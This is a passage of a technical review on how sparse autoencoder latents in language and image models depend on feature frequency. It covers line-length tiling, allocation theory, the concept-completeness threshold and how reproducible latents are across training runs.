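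In these theories, the shape comes from which words appear together, not from how common each word is. If the chance of two numbers appearing together depended mainly on their ratio, a similar mechanism might produce a logarithmic line. Cacioli's measurements would look the same under either explanation.

### Counting characters in a line

Some quantities that a language model tracks never appear in the text as words or digits. For example, to predict the next line break in a document with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters are already in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It uses a dictionary of ten million latents from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers.

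Ten latents responded to the position in the line. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Together they covered counts up to 150, and each successive latent was active over a wider range. The formula predicts this arrangement when small counts are more common than large ones.

The average activations for the 150 counts formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. When the researchers removed these dimensions from an early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else. The curve also shows the problem with Cacioli's distances, because a straight line between two distant counts cuts across the bends.

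Frequency could explain the widening. Every line that reaches its 100th character has passed its 10th, so small counts must be at least as common as large ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on text wrapped at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. With equal amounts of text at each width, a count near 10 would occur five to six times as often as a count near 100. The formula would then make latents five to six times as wide near 100 as near 10. However, this calculation is based on the test text, and the relevant frequencies are those in the data used to train the model and the dictionary.

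Growing uncertainty about the character count would also produce wider latents. The model is not given this count, so its first layer estimates it by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. The next layer refines the estimate. Errors in token length can add up along the line, so the estimate should be less certain at 100 characters than at 10. A latent that responds to a narrow range of estimates would then respond to a wide range of true counts. Probes for the count were off by about five characters on average, which confirms that the estimate is imprecise, but this average does not show how the error grows along the line.

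Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles this uncertainty. They found that latents had very similar widths in dictionaries of three sizes, so the widening probably does not depend on the number of latents available. They suggest that the start of the line is a fixed point from which the latents develop.

A training experiment could test whether frequency or uncertainty explains why the latents widen. If every line in the training text were about 100 characters long, all counts up to nearly 100 would be about equally common. Equal widths would support the frequency explanation, but if the latents still widened, that would support uncertainty. Researchers could also make every token the same length while keeping the frequencies unchanged, which would remove most of the uncertainty.

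### Brackets, tables and numbers in open models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar latents in open-weight models. They tested four kinds of ordered quantity: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row or column of a table, and the size of a number rounded down to a power of ten. They used existing sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models but had none for a third model, Qwen3-4B, so the evidence about latents comes only from Gemma.

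For each quantity, they took the 20 latents whose average activity varied most between values. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its average.

| Quantity | Selective latents, Gemma 2 2B | Selective latents, Gemma 2 9B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Different latents for different depths |
| Indentation | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | Mostly favour no indentation |
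| Table row | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | Mostly favour the first row |
| Size of number | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | No orderly pattern |

Bracket depth came closest to the pattern for character counts, but the evidence for fine tiling is limited. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 differed from them. A probe for depth was at least 99 per cent accurate on its training examples but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new ones.

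There are two possible explanations for the latents that favour the first row or no indentation. One is that common values get more latents, since every table has a first row but not every table has a tenth. The other is that these latents detect the beginning of a structure, which would be useful whether or not beginnings were the most common positions. Bassi and Tomar interpret several of them this way, and those latents responded to the lowest value of more than one quantity. Bassi and Tomar did not measure how often each value occurs, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

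The result for numbers is the hardest to reconcile with Cacioli's. Bassi and Tomar predicted the size of a number from the activations with moderate success, but the average activations had no clear order and needed four or five dimensions. None of the 20 latents rose or fell steadily with size, which is compatible with tiling because latents that tile a line should peak and then fall. But their responses were also erratic, which is evidence against tiling.

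The studies used different models and different text. Cacioli placed each number in the same few sentences, whereas Bassi and Tomar took numbers from ordinary web pages, where a number might be a price, a year or a score. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on natural text worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on natural text. The clean number line may therefore come partly from the simple sentences Cacioli used.

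## What theory predicts for sparse autoencoders

The latents that respond to character counts belong to a dictionary, which is trained with its own objective of reconstructing activations accurately with few active latents. Training for this objective could lead to more latents for common values even if the network itself did not favour them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath analysed the objective's consequences by modelling how a dictionary of fixed size divides its latents among a network's features.

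### One latent each for the most common features

Feature i is present in a fraction p_i of the activations, and n_i latents serve it. L_i(n_i) is the average loss on feature i when it is present, including both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features have directions at right angles. The losses on features that occur together then simply add up, and the best dictionary of N latents minimises

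$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The simplest features are either absent or present with a strength of 1. Without a latent, such a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. One latent can reconstruct it perfectly, which leaves only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't help. The first latent for feature i therefore lowers the total loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the probability that the feature occurs. The best dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most frequent features.

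Under this rule, a feature must be frequent enough to get a latent, but more frequent features don't get more latents. If three on-off features occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a dictionary of 100 latents needs only three latents to represent them. A dictionary of two latents misses the rarest feature.

If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), then with α = 0.5 a dictionary needs about 4.6 times as many latents to reach features ten times rarer.

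The toy models of networks also had thresholds, but in those models a rare feature could still be represented if it was important enough. A sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure how much the network relies on a feature. It depends instead on how often the feature occurs and how strongly the network represents it. Because the error is squared, leaving out a feature that is twice as strong adds four times as much to the loss. Rare features that the network represents weakly are therefore the most likely to be missing, even if the network relies on them heavily.

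### Features that vary continuously

A continuous feature, such as the angle of an edge, can make use of many latents. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as a power of the number of latents, L_i = n_i^−β. One more latent for feature i then lowers the total loss by about β p_i n_i^−(1+β). As with the cells, this benefit must be the same for every feature at the optimum, so

$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

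The allocation exponent is 1/(1+β). When β is large, a feature's first few latents achieve most of the possible improvement, so additional latents soon help more on a rarer feature. The table divides 100 latents among three continuous features with the same probabilities as before.

| β | Allocation exponent | Common feature (0.6) | Middle feature (0.3) | Rare feature (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
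| Near 0 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 43 | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 39 | 34 | 27 |

The first three rows match the earlier results for populations of cells. When β is close to 0, n^−β is approximately 1 − β log n, so minimising the loss maximises the average of log n, as in the information-maximising derivation. The row for β = 2 matches the cells with equal gain that minimise squared error, because their error is also inversely proportional to the square of their density. The density of latents becomes proportional to the input density only in the limit as β approaches 0, where extra latents hardly reduce the loss.

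### The spacing of latents along one property

So far, n_i has been the number of latents for a whole feature. Feature density is about how latents are spaced along a single property, and the same calculation applies if each p_i is the probability that the property falls within a short range of values.

Engineers know this problem as vector quantisation, in which a system replaces every data point with the nearest of n fixed points. Gersho (1979), in *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization*, extended an earlier formula by Bennett from single numbers to groups of numbers. The general result is Zador's theorem, which *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) describes as the central result of the classical theory. For squared error in k dimensions, as Koyuncu (2020), in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center*, states it, the best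 density of points is

$$d(s) \propto p(s)^{\,k/(k+2)}$$

In k dimensions, the distance between neighbouring points is proportional to d^−1/k, and the squared error is proportional to d^−2/k. So β is 2/k, and the exponent 1/(1+β) is k/(k+2). It is 1/3 along a curve and 1/2 on a surface, and it approaches 1 as k grows. According to *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces* (2025), k is the dimension of the curve or surface that contains the data. The exponent for a curve is therefore 1/3 even if the curve winds through an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

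In the earlier example of edge angles, the common angles were six times as frequent per degree as the oblique ones. With an exponent of 1/3, they would have 1.8 times the density of latents. A dictionary of 24 latents would have about 11 for the common angles and 13 for the oblique ones. The matched dictionary had 18 and 6, and the even one had 8 and 16.

The exponent also depends on which resource is limited. *Distributed Quantization Networks* (2012) gives the cube-root rule for a fixed number of points in one dimension. If the limit is instead on the entropy of the output (roughly, the average number of bits needed to record which point was used), the best points are evenly spaced. Rarely used points add little to the entropy, so there is no reason to limit their number. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, which is closer to the cube-root case.

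But a sparse autoencoder can combine several latents and adjust their strengths, rather than just pick the nearest point. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, notes that approximating a function with straight pieces typically makes β equal to 4/k, not 2/k. This would lower the exponent along a curve to 1/5.

A circle centred on the origin is a special case because two neighbouring latents can reconstruct every point on the arc between them exactly, so four latents at right angles are enough for perfect reconstruction. More latents still reduce the sparsity penalty. In this case, sparsity is therefore the reason for tiling, which means covering a manifold with many latents that are each active on a small part of it. With four latents, the strengths needed for a point add up to 27 per cent more than the radius on average. The excess is 5.5 per cent with 8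 latents and 0.6 per cent with 24. It falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of latents, so β is 2 and the exponent is again 1/3. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points on a circle, the loss did keep falling slightly as the dictionary grew to dozens of latents.

### When common features absorb the dictionary

Tiling may reduce the loss at the expense of rarer features. Brill had analysed how a neural network should divide its capacity among clusters of data, and Michaud and colleagues adapted the analysis to dictionaries. If every feature has the same β and frequencies follow the power law with α, the number of latents for the i-th most common feature is

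$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The dictionary contains features up to the rank at which n_i drops to about 1. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

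$$D(N) \propto N^{\,(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents learns only about five times as many features.

A single continuous feature can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated dictionaries in which the most frequent feature was continuous, the others were on-off, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all represented the one continuous feature.

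The result is very sensitive to β. At the optimum, the last latent for the continuous feature must be worth as much as the latent for the rarest feature found. For 100 million latents, this condition gives:

| β of the continuous feature | Features found |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 million |
| 0.2 | 7 million |
| 0.5 | 61 million |
| 1 | 99 million |

A researcher could not detect this problem just by checking that the loss follows a power law, because the model predicts one in both regimes. It predicts that the loss falls as N^−α when β is greater than α and as N^−β when β is less than α. In practice, the measured exponent also depends on the autoencoder's settings. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes a law that Gao and colleagues fitted to a model in the GPT-4 series, in which a larger dictionary helps more if more latents are active on each input. The law also includes an error floor that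 no dictionary can remove at a given level of sparsity.

### Why the tiling may stop early

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the regime where common features absorb most latents. Nobody knows how often a network's true features occur, which determines α, or what shape its feature manifolds have, which determines β.

To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B by activation frequency. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the power is −(1+α), so these slopes give an α of about −0.4 to −0.3. Taken literally, these values would put the dictionaries in the harmless regime, though the evidence is weak either way. Tiling would itself flatten the slope, because latents that share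 a common feature are each active less often than the feature. A more speculative estimate, from the rate at which language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

To estimate β, they trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling slowly as latents were added. Higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. For spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, β was only about 0.05, which is low enough to cause trouble for almost any positive α.

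The result changed when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a network represented the same value sometimes weakly and sometimes strongly. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying distance more realistic, and call this result probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds take up most of a dictionary's latents.

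The encoder's fixed thresholds are a likely reason. A latent whose threshold makes it active on a 30-degree arc of a circle with radius 1 would be active on an arc of about 122 degrees at radius 2, and would be inactive everywhere at radius 0.5. Narrow tiles therefore work at only one strength. The experiments covered two designs with such thresholds, ReLU and JumpReLU. In designs that keep only the K largest activations, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents, so these designs may be able to tile a manifold even when its strength varies.

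Real dictionaries provide only indirect evidence. If thousands of latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, many would have nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but few latents in the Gemma dictionaries did. In one of these dictionaries, the latents with near-duplicates mostly responded to single digits or letters, and each duplicate stayed inactive across more than 250 million tokens. A dictionary for the image network Inception-v1 had many more near-duplicates, but they might be redundant copies rather than tiles.

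### Capture, shattering and dilution

Tiling is not the only way to represent a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three arrangements:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths show the position.
- **Shattering:** each latent is active on its own part of the manifold, with little overlap.
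- **Dilution:** many partly redundant latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold.

The predictions about spacing apply most directly to shattering. Under capture, the number of latents depends on the dimension of the space that the manifold occupies, not on how often each value occurs. A captured circle needs the same few latents whether the angles are evenly distributed or concentrated around horizontal. Frequency can then affect only whether the dictionary contains the manifold, so the cut-off rule applies again, with each manifold requiring several latents. Under dilution, the number of latents near a value partly reflects redundancy, which the allocation model leaves out.

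Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. Each input combined four manifolds, and the dictionaries had 512 latents. They varied K, the number of latents that could be active at once, from 3 to 25. The manifolds were shattered when K was too low and diluted when it was too high. Small groups of latents reconstructed the manifolds best when K was about 4, but were easiest to identify from their activity patterns when K was about 8 to 16. Because the inputs were spread evenly over each manifold, the experiment cannot test whether common values get more latents.

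Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries of five designs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. None of the designs captured the manifolds for concepts such as dates, ages and temperatures compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied. They conclude that current dictionaries are in the dilution regime.

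The latents for years show why density is hard to define in that regime. Some were active around a particular decade, like a cell with a single preferred value. Others tracked the last digit and were active for one year in every ten. A count of latents per year would include each last-digit latent at many years, but the formula assumes that each latent has one peak.

A different kind of autoencoder could avoid the problem. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) describes a design in which each latent is a quadratic function of the activations, and a few latents together can describe a curved shape. If a few such latents represented a whole manifold, the number of latents would no longer show which values were common.

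### Where real dictionaries break the assumptions

The allocation model assumes that feature directions are at right angles and that each latent serves one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. In superposition, directions overlap, so an error on one feature can increase or cancel an error on another, and the total loss is no longer a sum of separate terms.

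Latents can also mix features. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, and B is present in half of the cases where A is. If A's latent points purely along A, the average squared error from B in those cases is 0.5. If training tilts the latent so that it always adds half of B, the error falls to 0.25. The mixed latent reconstructs activations better but matches neither feature exactly. Through this effect, called hedging, a feature below the cut-off can still distort the latents for more common features.

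Related features create another violation. "Golden retriever" occurs only where "dog" does, so a dictionary can use one fewer active latent on golden retrievers by representing both features with a single latent. In this case, called feature absorption, the general "dog" latent stays inactive on golden retrievers and therefore activates less often than dogs appear.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a test that includes these complications. It has 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, others depend on a parent feature, and their frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 per cent. They recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the network has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the cut-off rule as a working assumption for this test and treats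 roughly the 4,096 most frequent features as the ones a dictionary learns. But latents detect even their best-matching features imperfectly. The best design scored about 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, whereas probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97.

The cut-off can also come much earlier than the allocation model predicts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents, which under the model should be enough to find every feature. When frequencies varied over a realistic range, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variation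 in the activations.

Recovery depended on the autoencoder's design as well as on how common the features were. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. TopK fixes the number of active latents on each input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer solutions that reconstruct the activations well without finding the features.

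Better training can move the cut-off towards rarer features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares standard training with modified versions that include steps to revive inactive latents. The modified versions recovered substantially more features, including rare ones. The rank at which a real dictionary stops finding features therefore depends on its training, its size and the frequencies in the data.

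## Concept frequency and the features found in trained models

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on this model had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. If a dictionary only has room for sufficiently common features, the missing concepts should be the rarest in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this prediction on several hundred other concepts.

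### A threshold that moves with dictionary size

The study used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and some names were far more common than others. A person judged whether a latent was specific to the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman would not count as specific to Feynman, but a latent for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely count.

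Elements that appear often in the data almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all had none. The chance of finding a latent rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve, which was in a similar place for all four categories. In larger dictionaries, the curve moved towards rarer concepts. The chance always passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents.

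| Total latents | Alive latents | 1 divided by alive latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens | 1 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens | 11 |

Templeton and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should require about a billion alive latents. That is about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had, so the rule is an extrapolation. They also point out that if learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. If the larger dictionaries also trained on more text, the extra training could explain some of the movement in the threshold.

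The allocation model in the previous section can produce this rule in two different ways. One is for α, which sets how steeply frequency falls with rank, to be 0. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is then proportional to 1/i, which is Zipf's law for words, and a dictionary needs ten times as many latents to reach concepts ten times rarer. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain the rule. By contrast, with an α of 0.5 and a large β, so that continuous features need few latents, the threshold would have fallen almost 40-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries. The observed threshold fell roughly in proportion to the growth in alive latents, which was only about 11-fold.

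But the same rule also appears when common continuous features take up most of the dictionary. The threshold then falls as N^−(1+β), where N is the number of latents, whatever the value of α. With a β of 0.05, it would have fallen about 13-fold. The three curves overlap only approximately after rescaling, so they are too imprecise to distinguish a 13-fold fall from an 11-fold one. The rule of thumb describes which concepts have a latent, but not whether the other latents represent millions of different concepts or many small variations on a few.

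In a study of image networks, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on photographs of birds that people had labelled with 312 attributes. For each attribute, they looked for the small group of latents whose activity best matched the labels. Few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and the four photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to that attribute showed none. Klotz and colleagues say the match failed because the attribute is rare. The result is only suggestive, because it is one example from a dictionary with 256 latents, too few for every attribute to have its own.

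They also show that comparisons between latents and labels need a baseline. Even with random, untrained dictionaries, the match improved as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096, because a larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match. Accidental matches are less likely with Templeton and colleagues' method, because a person has to judge that a latent is specific to the concept.

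### Finding one latent and counting them all

The completeness study checks only whether each concept has a latent, so it tests for a cut-off in frequency. It doesn't test the formula for feature density, which predicts that a concept twice as common should have twice as many latents.

The threshold near 1/N is consistent with both ideas. If N latents were allocated in proportion to frequency, a concept with frequency p would get about Np of them, which is one latent when p is 1/N. The two ideas differ only for common concepts. For example, a concept that occurs once in 12,000 tokens has a thousand times the threshold frequency for the largest dictionary. A proportional rule would give it about 1,000 latents, and an allocation exponent of 1/2 would give it about 32. The cut-off rule would give it one if the concept is simply present or absent.

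In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which can be counted. The San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which is close to the growth in alive latents. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, an exponent of 1 predicts roughly this growth, while an exponent of 1/2 predicts only three or four latents in the largest dictionary.

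However, a cut-off could produce the same growth. Latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge respond to Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are separate concepts and rarer than the city. As the cut-off falls, more such places pass it, and a researcher could count each one's latent as a product of splitting the San Francisco latent. Larger dictionaries also add latents that do not come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

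The San Francisco example also covers only one concept, and it shows how the number of latents for that concept changes with dictionary size. To estimate the exponent, researchers would need to count the latents for many concepts of different frequencies in the same dictionary.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, used artificial data to count the latents learned for concepts of different frequencies. They created 800 features in ten clusters of 80. Each data point combined eight features from one cluster. Cluster frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the most common cluster was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Song and colleagues then trained a dictionary of only 80 latents and matched each latent to a true feature. The number of latents matched to a cluster was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency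 to the power 1.4.

The table compares this fitted rule with three others.

| Cluster | Share of data | Fitted rule (exponent 1.4) | Proportional (exponent 1) | Exponent 1/3 | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 34% | 38 | 27 | 13 | 80 |
| Second | 17% | 14 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Fifth | 6.8% | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Tenth | 3.4% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 0 |

An exponent above 1 does not contradict the allocation model, because the model's upper limit of 1 applies to continuous features and each cluster here is a set of 80 separate features. For such sets, the strict cut-off rule would use every latent on the most common one. The fitted counts fall between that extreme and proportionality, so they look like a blurred cut-off. The matching procedure may add to the blur, because it assigns every latent to some true feature, even if the two are not very similar.

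Counting a concept's latents in a real model would first require deciding which latents belong to it. Templeton and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings, so one could count all latents within a certain distance of a central one. The count would depend on the chosen distance and on how many subtopics the concept has, and common concepts probably have more subtopics.

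### The missing curve detectors

Latents are easier to count along a continuous property such as orientation, because each can be assigned to the angle at which it responds most. The image network InceptionV1, for example, has a family of units that respond to curves. Each unit responds most strongly to curves facing a certain way, but the family has gaps at some orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a dictionary on the part of the layer where these units are concentrated, then measured how the latents responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known units, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The network therefore covers orientation more completely than a count of its curve units suggests. The rotation experiments described earlier counted units tuned to edges,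 so they could have missed features in the same way.

This is evidence about coverage rather than density, because Gorton shows a selection of the new detectors and did not measure how often curves of each orientation appear in photographs. A full count of the detectors would also depend on how the dictionary was set up. For example, one unit in the layer responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the dictionary replaced it mainly with three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the latent for both weakened and the other two strengthened.

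The data used to train the dictionary also matter. Gorton used the network's own training photographs but sampled positions in each one in proportion to how strongly they activated the layer, which saved computation on backgrounds. As a result, the dictionary was trained on a different distribution than the network was, even though the photographs were the same.

### Is frequency in the network or in the dictionary's data?

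A latent is supposed to describe the network. If a concept never appears in the dictionary's training text, the dictionary will probably lack a latent for it. This limitation is fairly harmless, because the network may still have the feature and a dictionary trained on other text could find it. The main objection is that a dictionary might have a latent for a concept only because the concept is common in the dictionary's training text, even though the network doesn't use it.

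Training the dictionary on the same data as the network doesn't solve this. The network is more likely to use a concept that is common in its training data, but it may not. Using the same data also makes it impossible to separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the network's training data from the effect of its frequency in the dictionary's, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge of their own study.

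Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same two networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using either the bird photographs or photographs of everyday scenes. For CLIP, two of the four dictionary designs matched the bird labels best at 256 or 512 latents and then got worse. When these designs were trained on everyday scenes, the match stayed stable or kept improving in larger dictionaries. The network cannot explain this difference because it was the same in both cases, but the two collections differ in variety and in the concepts that people labelled, so the comparison doesn't isolate frequency.

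The example of purple underparts is informative because CLIP and DINOv2 were not trained on this bird collection. The attribute was rare in the dictionary's data, but its frequency in the networks' training data is unknown. If a new dictionary trained on more photographs of purple birds had a latent for the attribute, that would show that the gap was in the original dictionary. A linear probe could check whether the network represents the attribute at all. On average across attributes, probes matched the labels much better than any of the dictionaries did, so the networks represent much that the latents miss.

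In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether the network and the training data determine which latents a dictionary learns. They trained dictionaries on the same network and the same text, in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. If the network and data determined the latents, the dictionaries should contain the same ones.

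They paired the latents of the two dictionaries to make the directions in each pair as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The shared fraction was 42 per cent in dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M, but only 30 per cent in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

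Many unshared latents still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

These results are a problem both for the view that a dictionary lists the network's features and for the view that it simply mirrors its data. They also complicate the completeness study, because Templeton and colleagues had only one dictionary of each size. A concept near the threshold might have a latent in one run but not in the next, which could partly explain why the chance of finding a latent rises smoothly with frequency.

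Common latents may be more reproducible. Song and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and compared runs.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to partner in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

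Paired latents with higher similarity scores also tend to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with similarity scores above 0.58 received an average rating of 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that were active least often tended to have no counterpart in any other run, in line with the table. But a significant number of unshared latents were active more often than the latents that every run shared. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, studied a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the most agreement between runs, which could explain the different results.

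Their artificial data suggest another explanation. When a dictionary had a tenth as many latents as true features, both accuracy and agreement between runs were low. When it had twice as many, the latents matched the true features very well (0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With extra latents, there can be several good solutions, and different runs can reach different ones. If a common concept has more latents than necessary, those latents could therefore differ between runs even though every dictionary represents the concept well.

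For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens activated the latent.

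For the larger models, the descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, instead of its usual one, and scores fell to near chance. So the descriptions work only if the input has consistent structure, but the network need not have learned anything from it.

Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may largely preserve, or even strengthen, the sparse structure of text, in which any given word is usually absent. They leave open which of these happens.

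This matters for the completeness study because its concepts were single words. Suppose a random network passes on a distinct pattern for "iridium". A dictionary could learn a latent for that pattern if the word is common enough in its data, and a person reading the latent's description would count iridium as found. A relationship between a word's frequency and whether it has a latent could then appear even in a network that has learned nothing about chemistry. Repeating the completeness study on a random network would show how much of the relationship arises without training the network.

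There is good evidence that some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet do more than detect particular words. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to images of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and artificially increasing its activity changes what the model writes. But these tests cover only a few selected latents, not the hundreds of elements, cities, animals and foods that Templeton and colleagues used to derive their threshold.

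### Frequency effects that need no dictionary

Researchers can also look for frequency effects without a sparse autoencoder. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a musician to an instrument or a country to its capital, and examined whether the network's mapping from subject to object is approximately linear.

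Let s be the network's activations for the subject at a middle layer, and o the final activations from which it predicts the object. A linear representation of the relation is a single matrix W and vector b such that

$$o \approx W s + b$$

for most subjects in the relation. The researchers estimated W by measuring how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight examples. To test it, they used it to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, an edit to the activations for Miles Davis should make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

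They fitted these matrices in two OLMo models and in GPT-J, whose training data are public. For OLMo, they counted how often about 10,000 names appeared in the same training sequences, across roughly two trillion tokens. Relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often tended to have higher causality scores (a correlation of 0.82). The correlations were weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and the objects alone (0.59).

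Relations consistently had scores over 0.9 when their average number of joint appearances exceeded about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds also had linear representations.

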